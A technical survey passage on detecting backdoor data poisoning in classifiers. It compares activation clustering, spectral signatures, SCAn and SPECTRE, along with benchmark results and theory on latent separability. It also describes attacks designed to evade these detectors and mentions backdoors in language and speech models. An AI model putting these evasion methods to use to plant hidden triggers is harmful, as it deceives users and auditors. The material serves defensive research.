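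An average $S$ close to 1 means that the clusters are compact and far apart, while values near 0 are typical of points between clusters. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15. If a class scores above this threshold, the defender treats its smaller cluster as poison, assuming that the attacker has poisoned less than half of the class.

### The film reviews

Chen and colleagues tested the method on text from the start. They used 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, half positive and half negative, and a small network from WildML's tutorial *Implementing a CNN for Text Classification in TensorFlow*. The tutorial reserves a tenth of the sentences for testing, leaving about 4,798 of each kind for training. The researchers took a tenth of the positive reviews, added the signature "-travelerthehorse" to the end of each, labelled them as negative and added them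 to the training set. The trained network then classified positive reviews with this signature as negative.

With the tutorial's default settings, the network slides 384 filters along each review, each responding to a pattern of three, four or five neighbouring words. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so the last hidden layer is a vector of 384 numbers however long the review is. A filter that responds to the signature produces a large value in this vector whatever else the review contains.

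K-means split the negative class into clusters of 4,798 and 479 reviews. The smaller cluster contained exactly the poisoned reviews, so detection accuracy and F1 were both 100 percent. All three tests flagged the smaller cluster. It held 9 percent of the class, and a network trained without it classified 95 percent of its reviews as positive. The silhouette score for the split was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for the same class without poison.

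The researchers also wanted a person to be able to check the result without reading hundreds of reviews. They reduced the words to their stems and ran a topic model, which lists words that tend to occur together, on each cluster. The larger cluster's topic words included "bad", "dull" and "never". Both lists for the smaller cluster began with "travelerthehors", the stemmed form of the trigger, which the clustering algorithm does not look for. Other words included "good", "fun" and "funni", which are odd for reviews labelled negative. One review in that cluster begins "Best indie of the year, so far".

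This test was easy because the signature is an invented word that appears in every poisoned review and presumably nowhere else. The network learns a representation of the word only from poisoned examples, and the word stands out in a list of topic words. A trigger consisting of common words or a writing style would be harder to spot in such a list.

For images, the researchers summarized each cluster with a mosaic or an average of its images. The mosaic for the smaller speed-limit cluster clearly shows stop signs with notes stuck on them.

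### Digits and traffic signs

MNIST is a set of images of handwritten digits. The researchers used a small pattern of inverted pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger and labelled each image containing it as the next digit up, so every class was a target. With 10 percent of each class poisoned, activation clustering had an accuracy of 99.97 percent and an F1 of 99.96 percent, compared with 58.6 percent accuracy for clustering raw pixels.

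Clustering activations gave nearly the same results with 15 and 33 percent poison. But with 33 percent, clustering the raw pixels also worked fairly well, with an accuracy of 90.8 percent and an F1 of 86.4 percent, likely in part because k-means works better when the clusters are closer in size. The advantage of activations over pixels is therefore clearer when less of the data is poisoned.

On LISA, a set of US traffic signs that the researchers sorted into five classes, accuracy and F1 were both 100 percent at poison rates of 15 and 33 percent. The researchers could not plant a working backdoor at rates of 10 percent or less. The published results include no poison rate below about 9 percent of a class, whereas Tran and colleagues also tested about 5 percent.

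If a class contains natural groups, k-means might separate those instead of the poison. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with sixes, or with a mixture of fours, fives and sixes. They also took stop signs and speed limit signs with stickers on them and labelled them as warning signs, a class that already includes pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. F1 was at least 99.68 percent in all five of these experiments.

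### Results of the three tests

Separating the groups proved easier than deciding automatically whether a split was due to poison. Chen and colleagues ran the tests on ten classes, each with and without poison. These are seven of them:

| Class | Smaller cluster, poisoned / clean | Silhouette score, poisoned / clean | Reclassification score, poisoned / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 15% / 42% | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0 / 8.92 |
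| Digit 2 | 15% / 43% | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 8.35 |
| Digit 4 | 15% / 30% | 0.22 / 0.09 | 0 / 15.47 |
| Digits 7, 8 and 9 merged | 15% / 30% | 0.15 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 23.74 |
| Speed limits | 15% / 37% | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 3.54 |
| Warning signs | 29% / 45% | 0.09 / 0.09 | 0 / 5.83 |
| Negative reviews | 9% / 44% | 0.30 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 315.5 |

Exclusionary reclassification was correct every time. Some published scores do not match the percentages given for the same class. For example, the new network classified 100 percent of the excluded clean warning signs correctly, which should give a ratio far higher than the published 5.83. But no score is near the threshold of 1, so errors of this size would not change a verdict.

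The silhouette test was much less reliable. With a threshold of 0.10, it would flag three clean classes that scored 0.11. With 0.15, it would miss the poison in the speed-limit, warning-sign and digit-2 classes. A threshold of 0.12 would avoid false alarms on these clean classes but still miss two poisoned ones.

The silhouette score was least useful for the warning signs. It was 0.09 with and without poison, which contradicts the paper's statement that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes without poison. Even a trusted clean sample would not have helped to set a threshold, although the clustering separated the poisoned signs perfectly. The size test would also be unreliable, because the smaller cluster held 29 percent of the poisoned warning-sign class and 30 percent of the clean fours, so only reclassification clearly identified this poison.

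A rough calculation suggests why the silhouette scores are so low. After whitening, all ten components have equal variance, and nine of them may add distance between any two examples, even two in the same group. If the groups differ only along one component, where they do not overlap, and are normally distributed along the other nine, the score would be about 0.17 with 15 percent poison and 0.11 with 30 percent. A clean class split down the middle would score about 0.06. The highest measured scores exceed these figures, so real activations do not fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation explains how a perfect split can score barely higher than a meaningless one. Sträng and Dinh note more generally that even the best possible clustering of a dataset may have a low score.

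Pavlopoulos, Vardakas and Likas show in *Revisiting Silhouette Aggregation* that averaging the silhouette score over all points, as is usual, can also mislead when clusters differ greatly in size, because the largest cluster, normally the clean one in a poisoned class, dominates the average. They recommend averaging within each cluster first, then across clusters.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores did not distinguish clean sets of images from sets that included triggered ones, and many clean sets scored higher. This test was harder in one respect, because the networks had never trained on poisoned examples. The triggers instead exploited weaknesses that arose in ordinary training.

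Once a defender knows the source class, correcting the labels and continuing training can be faster than retraining from scratch. Chen and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network trained on data that was 33 percent poisoned. Continued training took 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full dataset. Continued training reduced the test error for each digit from 31–35 percent to at most 1.6 percent.

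### Features of the source class

Chen and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples form a separate cluster because they keep the features of their source class, the class the attacker took them from. A backdoored network must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from ordinary speed limit signs, so the two produce different activations. A stop sign with a sticker should produce activations similar to those of other stop signs. Training doesn't require the network to distinguish examples of the same class, so natural differences within a class should be smaller.

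They support this by plotting activations along their first three principal components. The plot includes the merged class of sevens, eights and nines, which they had poisoned with fours, fives and sixes, as well as ordinary fours, fives and sixes. The poisoned examples lie together, close to the ordinary examples of their source digits. The sevens, eights and nines are much less separate from one another.

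The plot fits the explanation, but it covers only one experiment and three dimensions, and the paper gives no measured distances. The reclassification results provide only indirect support. The new network assigned at least 90 percent of the excluded poisoned examples to their source class in nine of the ten classes, and 45 percent for the speed limits. These results show that the images still resemble their source class to a network without that backdoor, but they don't show that the backdoored network's last hidden layer keeps the same features.

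Tran and colleagues instead attributed the separation to the network's amplification of the trigger. The two explanations lead to different predictions if an attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. Those images would have no features from another class, but the network might still amplify the trigger. Chen and colleagues tested only poisoned examples that both contained a trigger and came from another class, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

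Chen et al. also saw no obvious way to evade the method. An attacker who controls only the data would have to make poisoned examples activate the network like clean examples of the target class, without knowing its architecture or training settings. This argument assumes that features of the poisoned examples' original class are hard to suppress, and the experiments did not include an attacker who tried to suppress them.

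### Clustering compared with a single direction

The spectral filter needs the poisoned examples to be a small minority whose offset dominates the top direction. Activation clustering can use up to ten directions, and whitening prevents the largest natural difference from dominating the distances. But the poisoned examples must form a cluster large enough for k-means to find.

The required size follows from the formula for k-means. Cutting a bell-shaped cloud in half puts $2/\pi$, or 64 percent, of its variance along that direction between the two clusters. After whitening, every direction has the same total variance, so k-means separates the poison only if the gap accounts for a larger share than this:

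$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\lVert\Delta\rVert^2} > \frac{2}{\pi}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each group along the offset, and the natural variation in other directions is assumed to be bell-shaped. The offset must be at least 4.4 standard deviations when 10 percent of the class is poisoned, 6.1 when 5 percent is poisoned, and 13.3 when 1 percent is poisoned.

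Some simple cases show where the methods should differ. Offsets are in standard deviations of the poisoned group:

| Situation within a class | Spectral filter | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% poison, offset of 6, equal natural variance in all directions | Finds the poison | Cuts the clean examples roughly in half |
| 10% poison, offset of 5, natural variance of 4 in another direction | Follows the natural direction and misses the poison | Finds the poison by a small margin |
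| 50% poison, large offset | Gives both groups similar scores | Separates the groups, but their sizes do not show which is poison |
| No poison | Deletes clean examples anyway | Splits the class, but the tests can clear it |

In the first case, the poisoned examples fall in a large cluster with many clean ones. The cluster sizes look normal, and the new network would probably classify most of that cluster correctly, so the tests would not flag the class as poisoned.

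Activation clustering also depends on the shape of the clusters, whereas the spectral filter does not need them to be compact. scikit-learn's *Demonstration of k-means assumptions* lists elongated clusters and clusters with unequal variances as limitations of k-means. Whitening evens out the variance of the class as a whole, but each group within it can still be elongated. Two triggers that shift the activations in different directions could also produce three groups, and k-means with two clusters would have to merge two of them. The experiments with several source classes did not test this, because the poisoned examples shared a trigger.

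Spectral signatures can work even when poisoned and clean activations separate poorly in a plot. Guo and colleagues give one-pixel triggers on CIFAR-10 as an example of poor separation, but Tran and colleagues used spectral signatures to remove most of the poisoned images in several attacks of this type.

The methods also need different settings. Chen and colleagues released their code in the open-source Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, whose *art.defences.detector.poison* module includes both methods. The clustering detector has no setting for the poison rate. The spectral detector sets the rate to 33 percent by default and multiplies it by 1.5, which means deleting about half of every class.

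## Stronger detectors and their measured limits (2019 to 2025)

Both 2018 methods can fail when the natural variation within a class is larger than the variation caused by the poison. Two later detectors, SCAn and SPECTRE, estimate the natural variation and divide it out before they look for poison. SCAn estimates it from a small set of trusted images from all classes. SPECTRE estimates it from the suspect class itself, using statistics that a minority of poisoned examples can distort only slightly.

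### Whitening with the clean covariance

In the earlier example with 10 percent poison and an offset of five units, the spectral filter failed because the variance along the offset was 3.25, less than the natural variance of 4 in another direction.

If the defender knew the clean mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, they could replace each activation vector $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}(x - \mu_c)$$

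This divides the values along each direction by the standard deviation of the clean examples, which is 2 for the natural direction and 1 for the offset. The variance along the natural direction falls from 4 to 1, while the variance along the offset stays at 3.25 and is now the larger of the two.

A defender who doesn't know which examples are clean might use the covariance of the whole class instead. But the poison has already inflated this covariance along the offset, so whitening divides that direction by $\sqrt{3.25}$:

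| | Variance in the natural direction | Variance along the offset |
|---|---|---|
| Before whitening | 4 | 3.25 |
| Whitened with the clean covariance | 1 | 3.25 |
| Whitened with the contaminated covariance | 1 | 1 |

Whitening a dataset with its own covariance gives it a variance of 1 in every direction, so it no longer has a top direction, however far the poisoned examples are from the clean ones.

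After whitening with the contaminated covariance, poisoned examples still differ from clean ones along the offset, with average squared distances from the mean of 6.5 and 0.4 respectively. With the clean covariance, these distances are 26 and 1, measured from the clean mean. The gap therefore shrinks from 25 to about 6, and chance variation in dozens of other directions can easily hide it. Activation clustering can still work after ordinary whitening because k-means separates examples into groups, and the groups remain even when all the variances are equal.

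### SCAn: one group or two

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, presented SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyzer. It treats an activation vector $r$ from class $t$ as the sum of two parts:

$$r = \mu_t + u$$

The vector $\mu_t$ is the same for the whole class, and $u$ is the variation within the class. In face recognition, $\mu_t$ would represent the person and $u$ the pose, expression and lighting. SCAn assumes that $u$ has the same distribution in every class, so a smile, for example, changes the activations in much the same way for everyone. The defender can then estimate the covariance of $u$, written $S_u$, from clean images of all classes and apply it to a class that may contain poison.

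SCAn examines each class of the training set as follows:

1. Divide the examples into two groups at random.
2. Estimate the mean of each group.
3. Move each example to the group whose mean is nearer, measuring distance after whitening with $S_u$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the groups stop changing.
5. Test whether two groups describe the class much better than one.

The first four steps are essentially k-means on whitened activations. The test in step 5 is a likelihood ratio. If $m(r)$ is the mean of the group that contains $r$, the test statistic is

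$$J_t = \sum_{r}\left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_u^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-m(r))^\top S_u^{-1}(r-m(r))\right]$$

Each term measures how much closer an example is to its group's mean than to the mean of the class. If the means are simple averages and the two groups are the clean and poisoned examples, the sum reduces to

$$J_t = n\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^\top S_u^{-1}\Delta$$

This is $n$ times the quantity that k-means maximises, with the offset measured in units of natural variation. The poison doesn't inflate those units, so SCAn can work with smaller offsets than activation clustering. Under the simplified assumptions used earlier for k-means, 10 percent poison has to lie 2.7 standard deviations away instead of 4.4, and 1 percent poison 8.0 instead of 13.3.

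$J_t$ is positive for clean classes too, because two means always fit at least as well as one. SCAn therefore measures how far each class's $J_t$ lies from the median across classes, divides this by a typical deviation, and flags the class if the result exceeds $e^2$, or about 7.4. This works only if most classes are clean. $J_t$ also tends to be higher for large classes because it is a sum over examples, so differences in class size could make the comparison less reliable.

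Tang and colleagues developed SCAn alongside an attack designed to defeat activation clustering. The attack's trigger changes the network's answer only for images from one source class. The attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but keeps their correct labels, so the network can't rely on the trigger alone. The researchers planted such backdoors in 1,376 networks trained on German traffic signs, typically with 800 mislabelled images, or 2 percent of the training set. At a threshold that caught 95 percent of the target classes, activation clustering wrongly flagged 77.5 percent of the clean classes and SCAn 0.15 percent. With ordinary triggers, neither method flagged any clean class at that threshold.

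SCAn's main drawback is that it needs trusted data. The researchers usually set aside 10 percent of the dataset for this, though 0.3 percent was enough in one test. SCAn still worked when up to 17 percent of each class in the supposedly clean set was contaminated. With 1 percent trusted data, it began to miss target classes once the attacker used eight triggers, each with its own target. An attacker who targets more than half of the classes can defeat the comparison with the median, but the attack then becomes less effective and more noticeable. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attack success fell from 99.3 to 58.4 percent and ordinary accuracy from 76.3 to 71.1 percent.

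The researchers also tried to evade SCAn by repeatedly adjusting the trigger, retraining the network and checking the score. After 10,000 rounds, which took a month on two GPUs, the score had not fallen meaningfully. This is some evidence of robustness, but only against one way of searching for a trigger.

### SPECTRE: estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

SPECTRE, which Hayase and colleagues published in 2021, needs no trusted images. Its input is the activations of one class and an estimate of the poison rate. The steps are:

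1. Project the activations onto the $k$ directions in which they vary most.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Give each example an outlier score.
5. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the estimated number of poisoned ones.

The estimator in step 2 comes from work in robust statistics by Diakonikolas and colleagues. Such estimators identify examples that would be very unlikely under a normal distribution, give them less weight and estimate the covariance again. If the clean examples are normally distributed, the remaining error is roughly proportional to the poison rate, wherever the attacker places the poisoned examples.

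This guarantee requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of activations. With 4,096 activations, $d^2$ alone is about 17 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore has to project the activations onto $k$ dimensions first. If $k$ is too small, the projection can lose the direction that separates poisoned examples from clean ones. If $k$ is too large, it includes directions in which even the clean examples are far from normally distributed, and the estimate fails.

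No fixed $k$ worked for every attack. With $k = 20$, SPECTRE removed 76.5 percent of the poison on average but none in the worst case. With $k = 100$, the average was 86.8 percent and the worst case 4 percent. SPECTRE therefore tries many values. For each one, it deletes the suspected examples, whitens the whole class with the covariance of those that remain, and computes the average outlier score. If the deletion was correct, the remaining covariance is clean and the poisoned examples get very high scores, so SPECTRE chooses the $k$ with the highest average. This raised the average removal to 98.2 percent and the worst case to 87.1 percent.

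The same search identifies the target class by picking the class with the highest average score. It picked correctly in every experiment in which the attack succeeded more than 33 percent of the time. SPECTRE then deletes images only from that class. The search picks a class even when the dataset contains no poisoned images.

The outlier score in step 4 weighs all directions but favours those with unusually high variance. Let $\tilde\Sigma$ be the covariance of the whitened data and $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert$ its largest variance in any direction. The score is

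$$\tau = \frac{\tilde{x}^\top Q\,\tilde{x}}{\operatorname{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert - 1}\right)$$

where $\alpha = 4$ in all the experiments. In the example above, the natural direction gets a weight of 1 and the offset direction a weight of $e^4$, or about 55. With $\alpha = 0$, every direction counts equally and the score depends only on the length of $\tilde{x}$. As $\alpha$ grows, only the top direction matters, as in the spectral filter.

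The two extremes, scoring by the top direction and scoring by length, each did poorly in one attack. In a one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images, the top direction missed 118, length missed 3 and $\alpha = 4$ missed none. In a weaker attack with three pixels and about 62 poisoned images, length missed 22 and the other two scores missed 5 each.

Hayase and colleagues also tested how much the robust covariance matters. The table shows how many poisoned images SPECTRE removed with different kinds of whitening:

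| Trigger | Poisoned images | Without whitening | Ordinary covariance | Robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 471 | 500 |
| Wave pattern | 250 | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Wave pattern | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two wave patterns | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
| Two wave patterns | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |

Ordinary whitening often helped. This fits the calculation above, because poisoned examples can still lie further out than clean ones after whitening equalises the variances. But its results were erratic, and in the last row it did worse than no whitening. With the full method, attack success after retraining was at most 0.4 percent in all 15 tests with pixel and wave triggers, including those where the original spectral filter had left the backdoor almost intact.

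The guarantee for the covariance estimate doesn't by itself prove that SPECTRE stops backdoors. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, gave the first such proof for a simplified setting. They also found that when 3 percent of participants were malicious, a few poisoned contributions got past every defence they tested in each round. Over 12,000 rounds, attack success approached 100 percent against every defence, though most slowly against SPECTRE.

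### Four detectors on the same attacks

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, ran all four detectors on the same attacks. They used 150 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, which is 0.3 percent of the training set and about 3 percent of the target class. The table gives the share of these images that each detector removed, averaged over three runs:

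| Trigger | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 98% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Blended image | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Faint pattern that differs for each image | 64% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Visible pattern that differs for each image | 88% | 31% | 63% | 100% |
| Patch on correctly labelled images | 94% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| Patch that works on one source class | 63% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

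All four detectors found the patch, the type of trigger most early papers used, so this test hardly distinguishes them. Their results differed clearly on the blended image. SPECTRE was also the most precise, removing 0.2 percent of the clean images in each of these tests, while spectral signatures removed more than 4 percent.

Averages such as 33 and 67 percent probably mean that a method found all the poison in some runs and none in others, as expected from methods that split a class in two and then accept or reject a whole group.

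As in earlier tests, the share of poisoned images removed did not determine whether the backdoor survived. Spectral signatures removed 88 percent of the images with the visible image-specific pattern, but the attack still worked 72 percent of the time after retraining. Removing 64 percent of the images with the faint pattern reduced attack success to 1 percent.

The spectral filter detected few or no poisoned images in the hidden-trigger attack that Saha and colleagues published in 2019 or in WaNet, a 2021 attack. However, when Qi and colleagues planted WaNet through the training data alone, they saw two distinct groups in a plot.

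### How the ranking changes

SPECTRE's lead does not carry over to every dataset. Here is the share of poisoned images removed for blended triggers in four of the tests by Qi and colleagues:

| Dataset and poison | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 150 images (0.3%) | 54% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, 300 images (0.6%) | 67% | 85% | 95% | 99% |
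| German traffic signs, 0.3% | 71% | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Imagenette, 0.3% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Percentages here refer to the whole training set. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and its trigger was a blended noise image instead of the picture used in the other tests.

Doubling the poison on CIFAR-10 changed activation clustering from useless to fairly effective. The k-means formula predicts this kind of jump, because the offset needed to separate the poison falls from about 7.9 standard deviations with 150 poisoned images to 5.7 with 300. Activation clustering still deleted 16 percent of the clean images with the doubled poison. For the faint image-specific pattern, the recall of spectral signatures fell from 64 to 19 percent when the poison was doubled.

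On the traffic signs, SPECTRE found none of the poison for three of the four ordinary attacks, while spectral signatures found between 71 and 98 percent. SPECTRE deletes images from only one class, and it probably picked the wrong one. Spectral signatures avoided this mistake by deleting images from every class, which also removed about 18 percent of the clean data. SPECTRE's results also varied when the training data had been compressed into a few synthetic images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports an accuracy of at most 50 percent on one dataset, STL10.

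SCAn's results on the traffic signs show how much the amount of poison matters. Tang and colleagues reported that SCAn detected their own attack almost perfectly when 2 percent of the training set was mislabelled. When Qi and colleagues used 0.3 percent and a different network, SCAn found none of the poisoned images.

Qi and colleagues gave spectral signatures and SPECTRE the true number of poisoned images, which a defender wouldn't know. For activation clustering, they deleted any cluster smaller than 35 percent of its class instead of using the reclassification test that Chen and colleagues recommended. For SCAn, they lowered the threshold from $e^2$ to $e$, which makes it more sensitive. They also trained each network with and without random changes to the images, such as flips and crops, and reported whichever result was better for the detector. The detectors' scores are therefore closer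 to an upper bound than to what a defender should expect.

### Results from larger benchmarks

*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared 12 attacks and 16 defences on four image datasets and four types of network, with 0.1 to 10 percent of the training set poisoned. Its software includes SCAn and SPECTRE, but the paper discusses results only for the two 2018 detectors. On CIFAR-10, attack success after filtering with either detector mostly rose with the poison rate. The researchers suggest that a filter misses more poisoned images when there are more to find.

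This is consistent with the improvement from 150 to 300 images in the tests by Qi and colleagues. A detector with higher recall can still miss more poisoned images, and BackdoorBench covers much higher poisoning rates. At the highest rate, about half of the target class is poisoned, and neither the spectral scores nor the cluster sizes can identify the poisoned images.

BackdoorBench also shows that results on easy cases were unrepresentative. Most defences handled BadNets well, but the blended trigger, which dates from 2017, remained difficult on all four datasets. Most also did considerably worse on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on the three smaller datasets.

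Later tests were harsher, so the measurements up to 2024 are most useful as a record of how the methods developed. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences. More than 73 percent of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but about 20 percent on the full ImageNet dataset. Only about 58 percent of the papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence.

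Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. Of the four detectors compared here, they tested only spectral signatures, with its default settings. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training images each, the backdoor often survived. The middle column is a calculation for attacks that take their images from other classes:

| Poisoned share of the training set | Poisoned share of the target class | Average attack success after filtering |
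|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 41% |
| 1% | 50% | 64% |
| 5% | 83% | 80% |
| 20% | 95% | 95% |

Most of these poor results fall outside the conditions for which Tran and colleagues designed the filter. It needs the poisoned examples to be a small minority of their class, but with 5 percent of CIFAR-100 poisoned, the clean images in that class are the minority and the filter deletes them first. When a dataset has many classes, a low overall poison rate can therefore leave most of one class poisoned. The defender has no simple way to tell when this has happened.

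The larger datasets were hard for almost every defence. On ImageNet, only Metasift, which does not inspect activations, kept attack success at 1 percent or less while preserving ordinary accuracy. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 ten times, attack success varied widely between runs for more than half of the defences. Most published comparisons use far fewer runs, so small differences between detectors may be due to chance.

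## Why poisoned examples separate, and why they need not (2022 to 2026)

SCAn, SPECTRE and the two 2018 methods all rely on latent separability. According to Qi and colleagues, this assumes that poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the target class, while the examples of every other class form only one cluster. Without the second condition, a detector could not tell a poisoned class from a clean class that naturally forms two clusters.

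They measured the separation between poisoned and clean images in the target class with the silhouette score, for the six attacks in their comparison of detectors on CIFAR-10. The score ranged from 0.26 for the blended image to 0.47 for the patch. The two groups were partly separate even in the blended attack, where activation clustering and SCAn removed none of the poisoned images.

### Two explanations of the separation

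Qi and colleagues describe two explanations, which they consider heuristic and complementary. One, from Tran and colleagues, is that the trigger's signal overwhelms all other features, such as those of the stop sign under the sticker.

The last layer shows how strong this signal has to be. It gives each class $c$ a score $w_c \cdot a + b_c$, where $a$ is the activation vector, and picks the class with the highest score. Suppose the sticker adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations of a stop sign. The score for "speed limit" ($t$) then exceeds the score for "stop sign" ($s$) only if

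$$(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta \;>\; (w_s - w_t)\cdot a + b_s - b_t$$

The right-hand side is the margin by which the network would score "stop sign" above the attacker's label without the sticker. The same sticker has to overcome this margin on nearly every stop sign, including the most obvious ones, so its effect is larger than needed on most of the others.

On this account, a poisoned image has the activations of the original image plus a large shift that all poisoned images share. Poisoned images from different source classes should therefore stay apart, and each group should be about as spread out as its source class.

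The other explanation is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule, such as "sticker means speed limit", and ignores the rest of the image. Detecting the sticker and recognizing real speed limit signs are then almost unrelated tasks with the same output, and nothing in training makes their activations similar. A stop sign and a warning sign with the same sticker should produce nearly the same activations, so the poisoned examples should form a tight cluster, though it may be close to the clean examples.

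A large shared shift adds a lot of variance in one direction, which suits the spectral filter. A tight cluster at a moderate distance adds less variance, but k-means may still find it.

The evidence is mixed. In Chen and colleagues' plot, poisoned digits lay close to ordinary digits of their source class, as expected if they kept their original features. *SCRUB-FL* describes poisoned examples as becoming more alike, which fits the shortcut explanation. Qi and colleagues did not test the two explanations against each other, but two of their six attacks provide some evidence.

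If a backdoor works on only one source class, the network can't rely on the trigger alone. Poisoned images from such a backdoor still separated, with a silhouette score of 0.29, so a rule that ignores image content can't fully explain the separation.

The other is the patch on correctly labelled images, which scored 0.40. These images already belong to the target class, so Chen and colleagues' source-class explanation does not obviously apply. But attacks of this type often distort the images to make them harder to recognise, and the distortion may introduce features of other classes.

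### What a working backdoor requires

The detectors need to separate stop signs with stickers from ordinary speed-limit signs, but the inequality above separates them only from ordinary stop signs.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026), which studies language models that reason in activations instead of words, proves a similar minimal guarantee. If the backdoor works at least once and the model answers at least one clean input correctly, the difference between the output weights for the backdoor's answer and the correct answer separates at least one triggered input from one clean input. This guarantee is of little help to a defender sorting thousands of training examples.

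Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls only the data can plant a working backdoor with so little separation between clean and poisoned examples that all four detectors miss most of the poisoned ones. The poison was much easier to detect when they used about 1,000 poisoned images. Even with fewer, a linear classifier given the true labels still found some difference between the two groups. Attackers who control the training process can make the groups indistinguishable, but whether poisoned data alone can do so was still an open question.

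Poisoned examples may also fail to form a visible cluster when the attack isn't designed to hide them. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) applied activation clustering to speech language models, which perform several tasks on audio. In one attack involving the speaker's age, the poisoned examples formed no apparent cluster when the researchers plotted them along their principal components. Such a plot shows only the directions of greatest variance, so the examples could still have been separate in other directions.

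Poisoned examples that don't separate from clean ones in one layer may separate in another. *Kill it with FIRE* (2026) cites evidence that the difference between clean and poisoned examples can be largest before the last hidden layer. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) notes that a network can produce similar activations for clean and triggered inputs while relying on different internal components. A defender who finds no cluster in one layer therefore can't conclude that the backdoor has no detectable effect inside the network.

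### The trigger as a feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) questions whether poisoned examples are outliers. It argues that a trigger is a feature like any other, and that nothing in the data has to show that an attacker put it there. Aleksander Mądry, one of the co-authors, had also worked on spectral signatures.

In their first example, they generated pictures of hats and pasted them onto ImageNet photographs of cats, leaving the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made a network trained on this data more likely to classify them as cats. The hats are a backdoor, but a cat in a hat is also a plausible photograph with a correct label.

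In the second example, nobody changes the training data. Adding a tennis ball to an image can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". That label is arguably correct, because the image now contains a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a CIFAR-10 case without this problem, in which adding antlers to images of other classes makes networks more likely to classify them as deer.

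*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) had already shown that ordinary objects in existing image collections can serve as triggers. Classifiers trained with such triggers were accurate on both clean and triggered images, and only slightly less accurate on clean images than classifiers without a backdoor.

From examples like these, Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that detecting poisoned examples is an ill-defined task unless the defender makes assumptions about the data or the attack. The same dataset could contain cats in hats because some owners really put hats on their cats, or because an attacker pasted the hats in. A detector given only the dataset must flag the same images in both cases, so it is wrong in at least one.

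They go through existing defences and identify what each type assumes:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate activations | The attack produces little separation |
| The trigger is small or has some other known form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
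| Features that appear in many examples are enough for good accuracy | The network also needs features that appear in only a few examples |

### What the argument leaves possible

The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset and against every trigger, but it doesn't prove that common attacks are hard to detect. The results for patches show that many are easy to detect.

It is also strongest when the labels are correct, as with the hats. A person can see that a stop sign labelled as a speed limit is a mistake, whoever made it. The reclassification test by Chen and colleagues uses this kind of evidence. It assumes that labels should match what the images show, which most defenders would accept.

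Information from outside the dataset helps too. SCAn uses a set of trusted images, and a defender who knows which images came from an unreliable source can compare them with the rest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a defender who has labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs. If the backdoor entered training only through the labels, a defender with as many examples as the attacker used can run the same training procedure to recover the rule that activates it. This doesn't help a defender find the first triggered example.

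*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) prove that an attacker who trains the model and can tamper with more than its data can plant undetectable backdoors. These proofs therefore do not show that poisoned data can escape detection.

For some defenders, the distinction between a trigger and a natural feature may not matter. If adding a hat makes the classifier label any animal a cat, a company that relies on the classifier has a problem even if the hats got into the data by accident. The origin of the hats matters more to someone investigating an attack.

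### Feature strength

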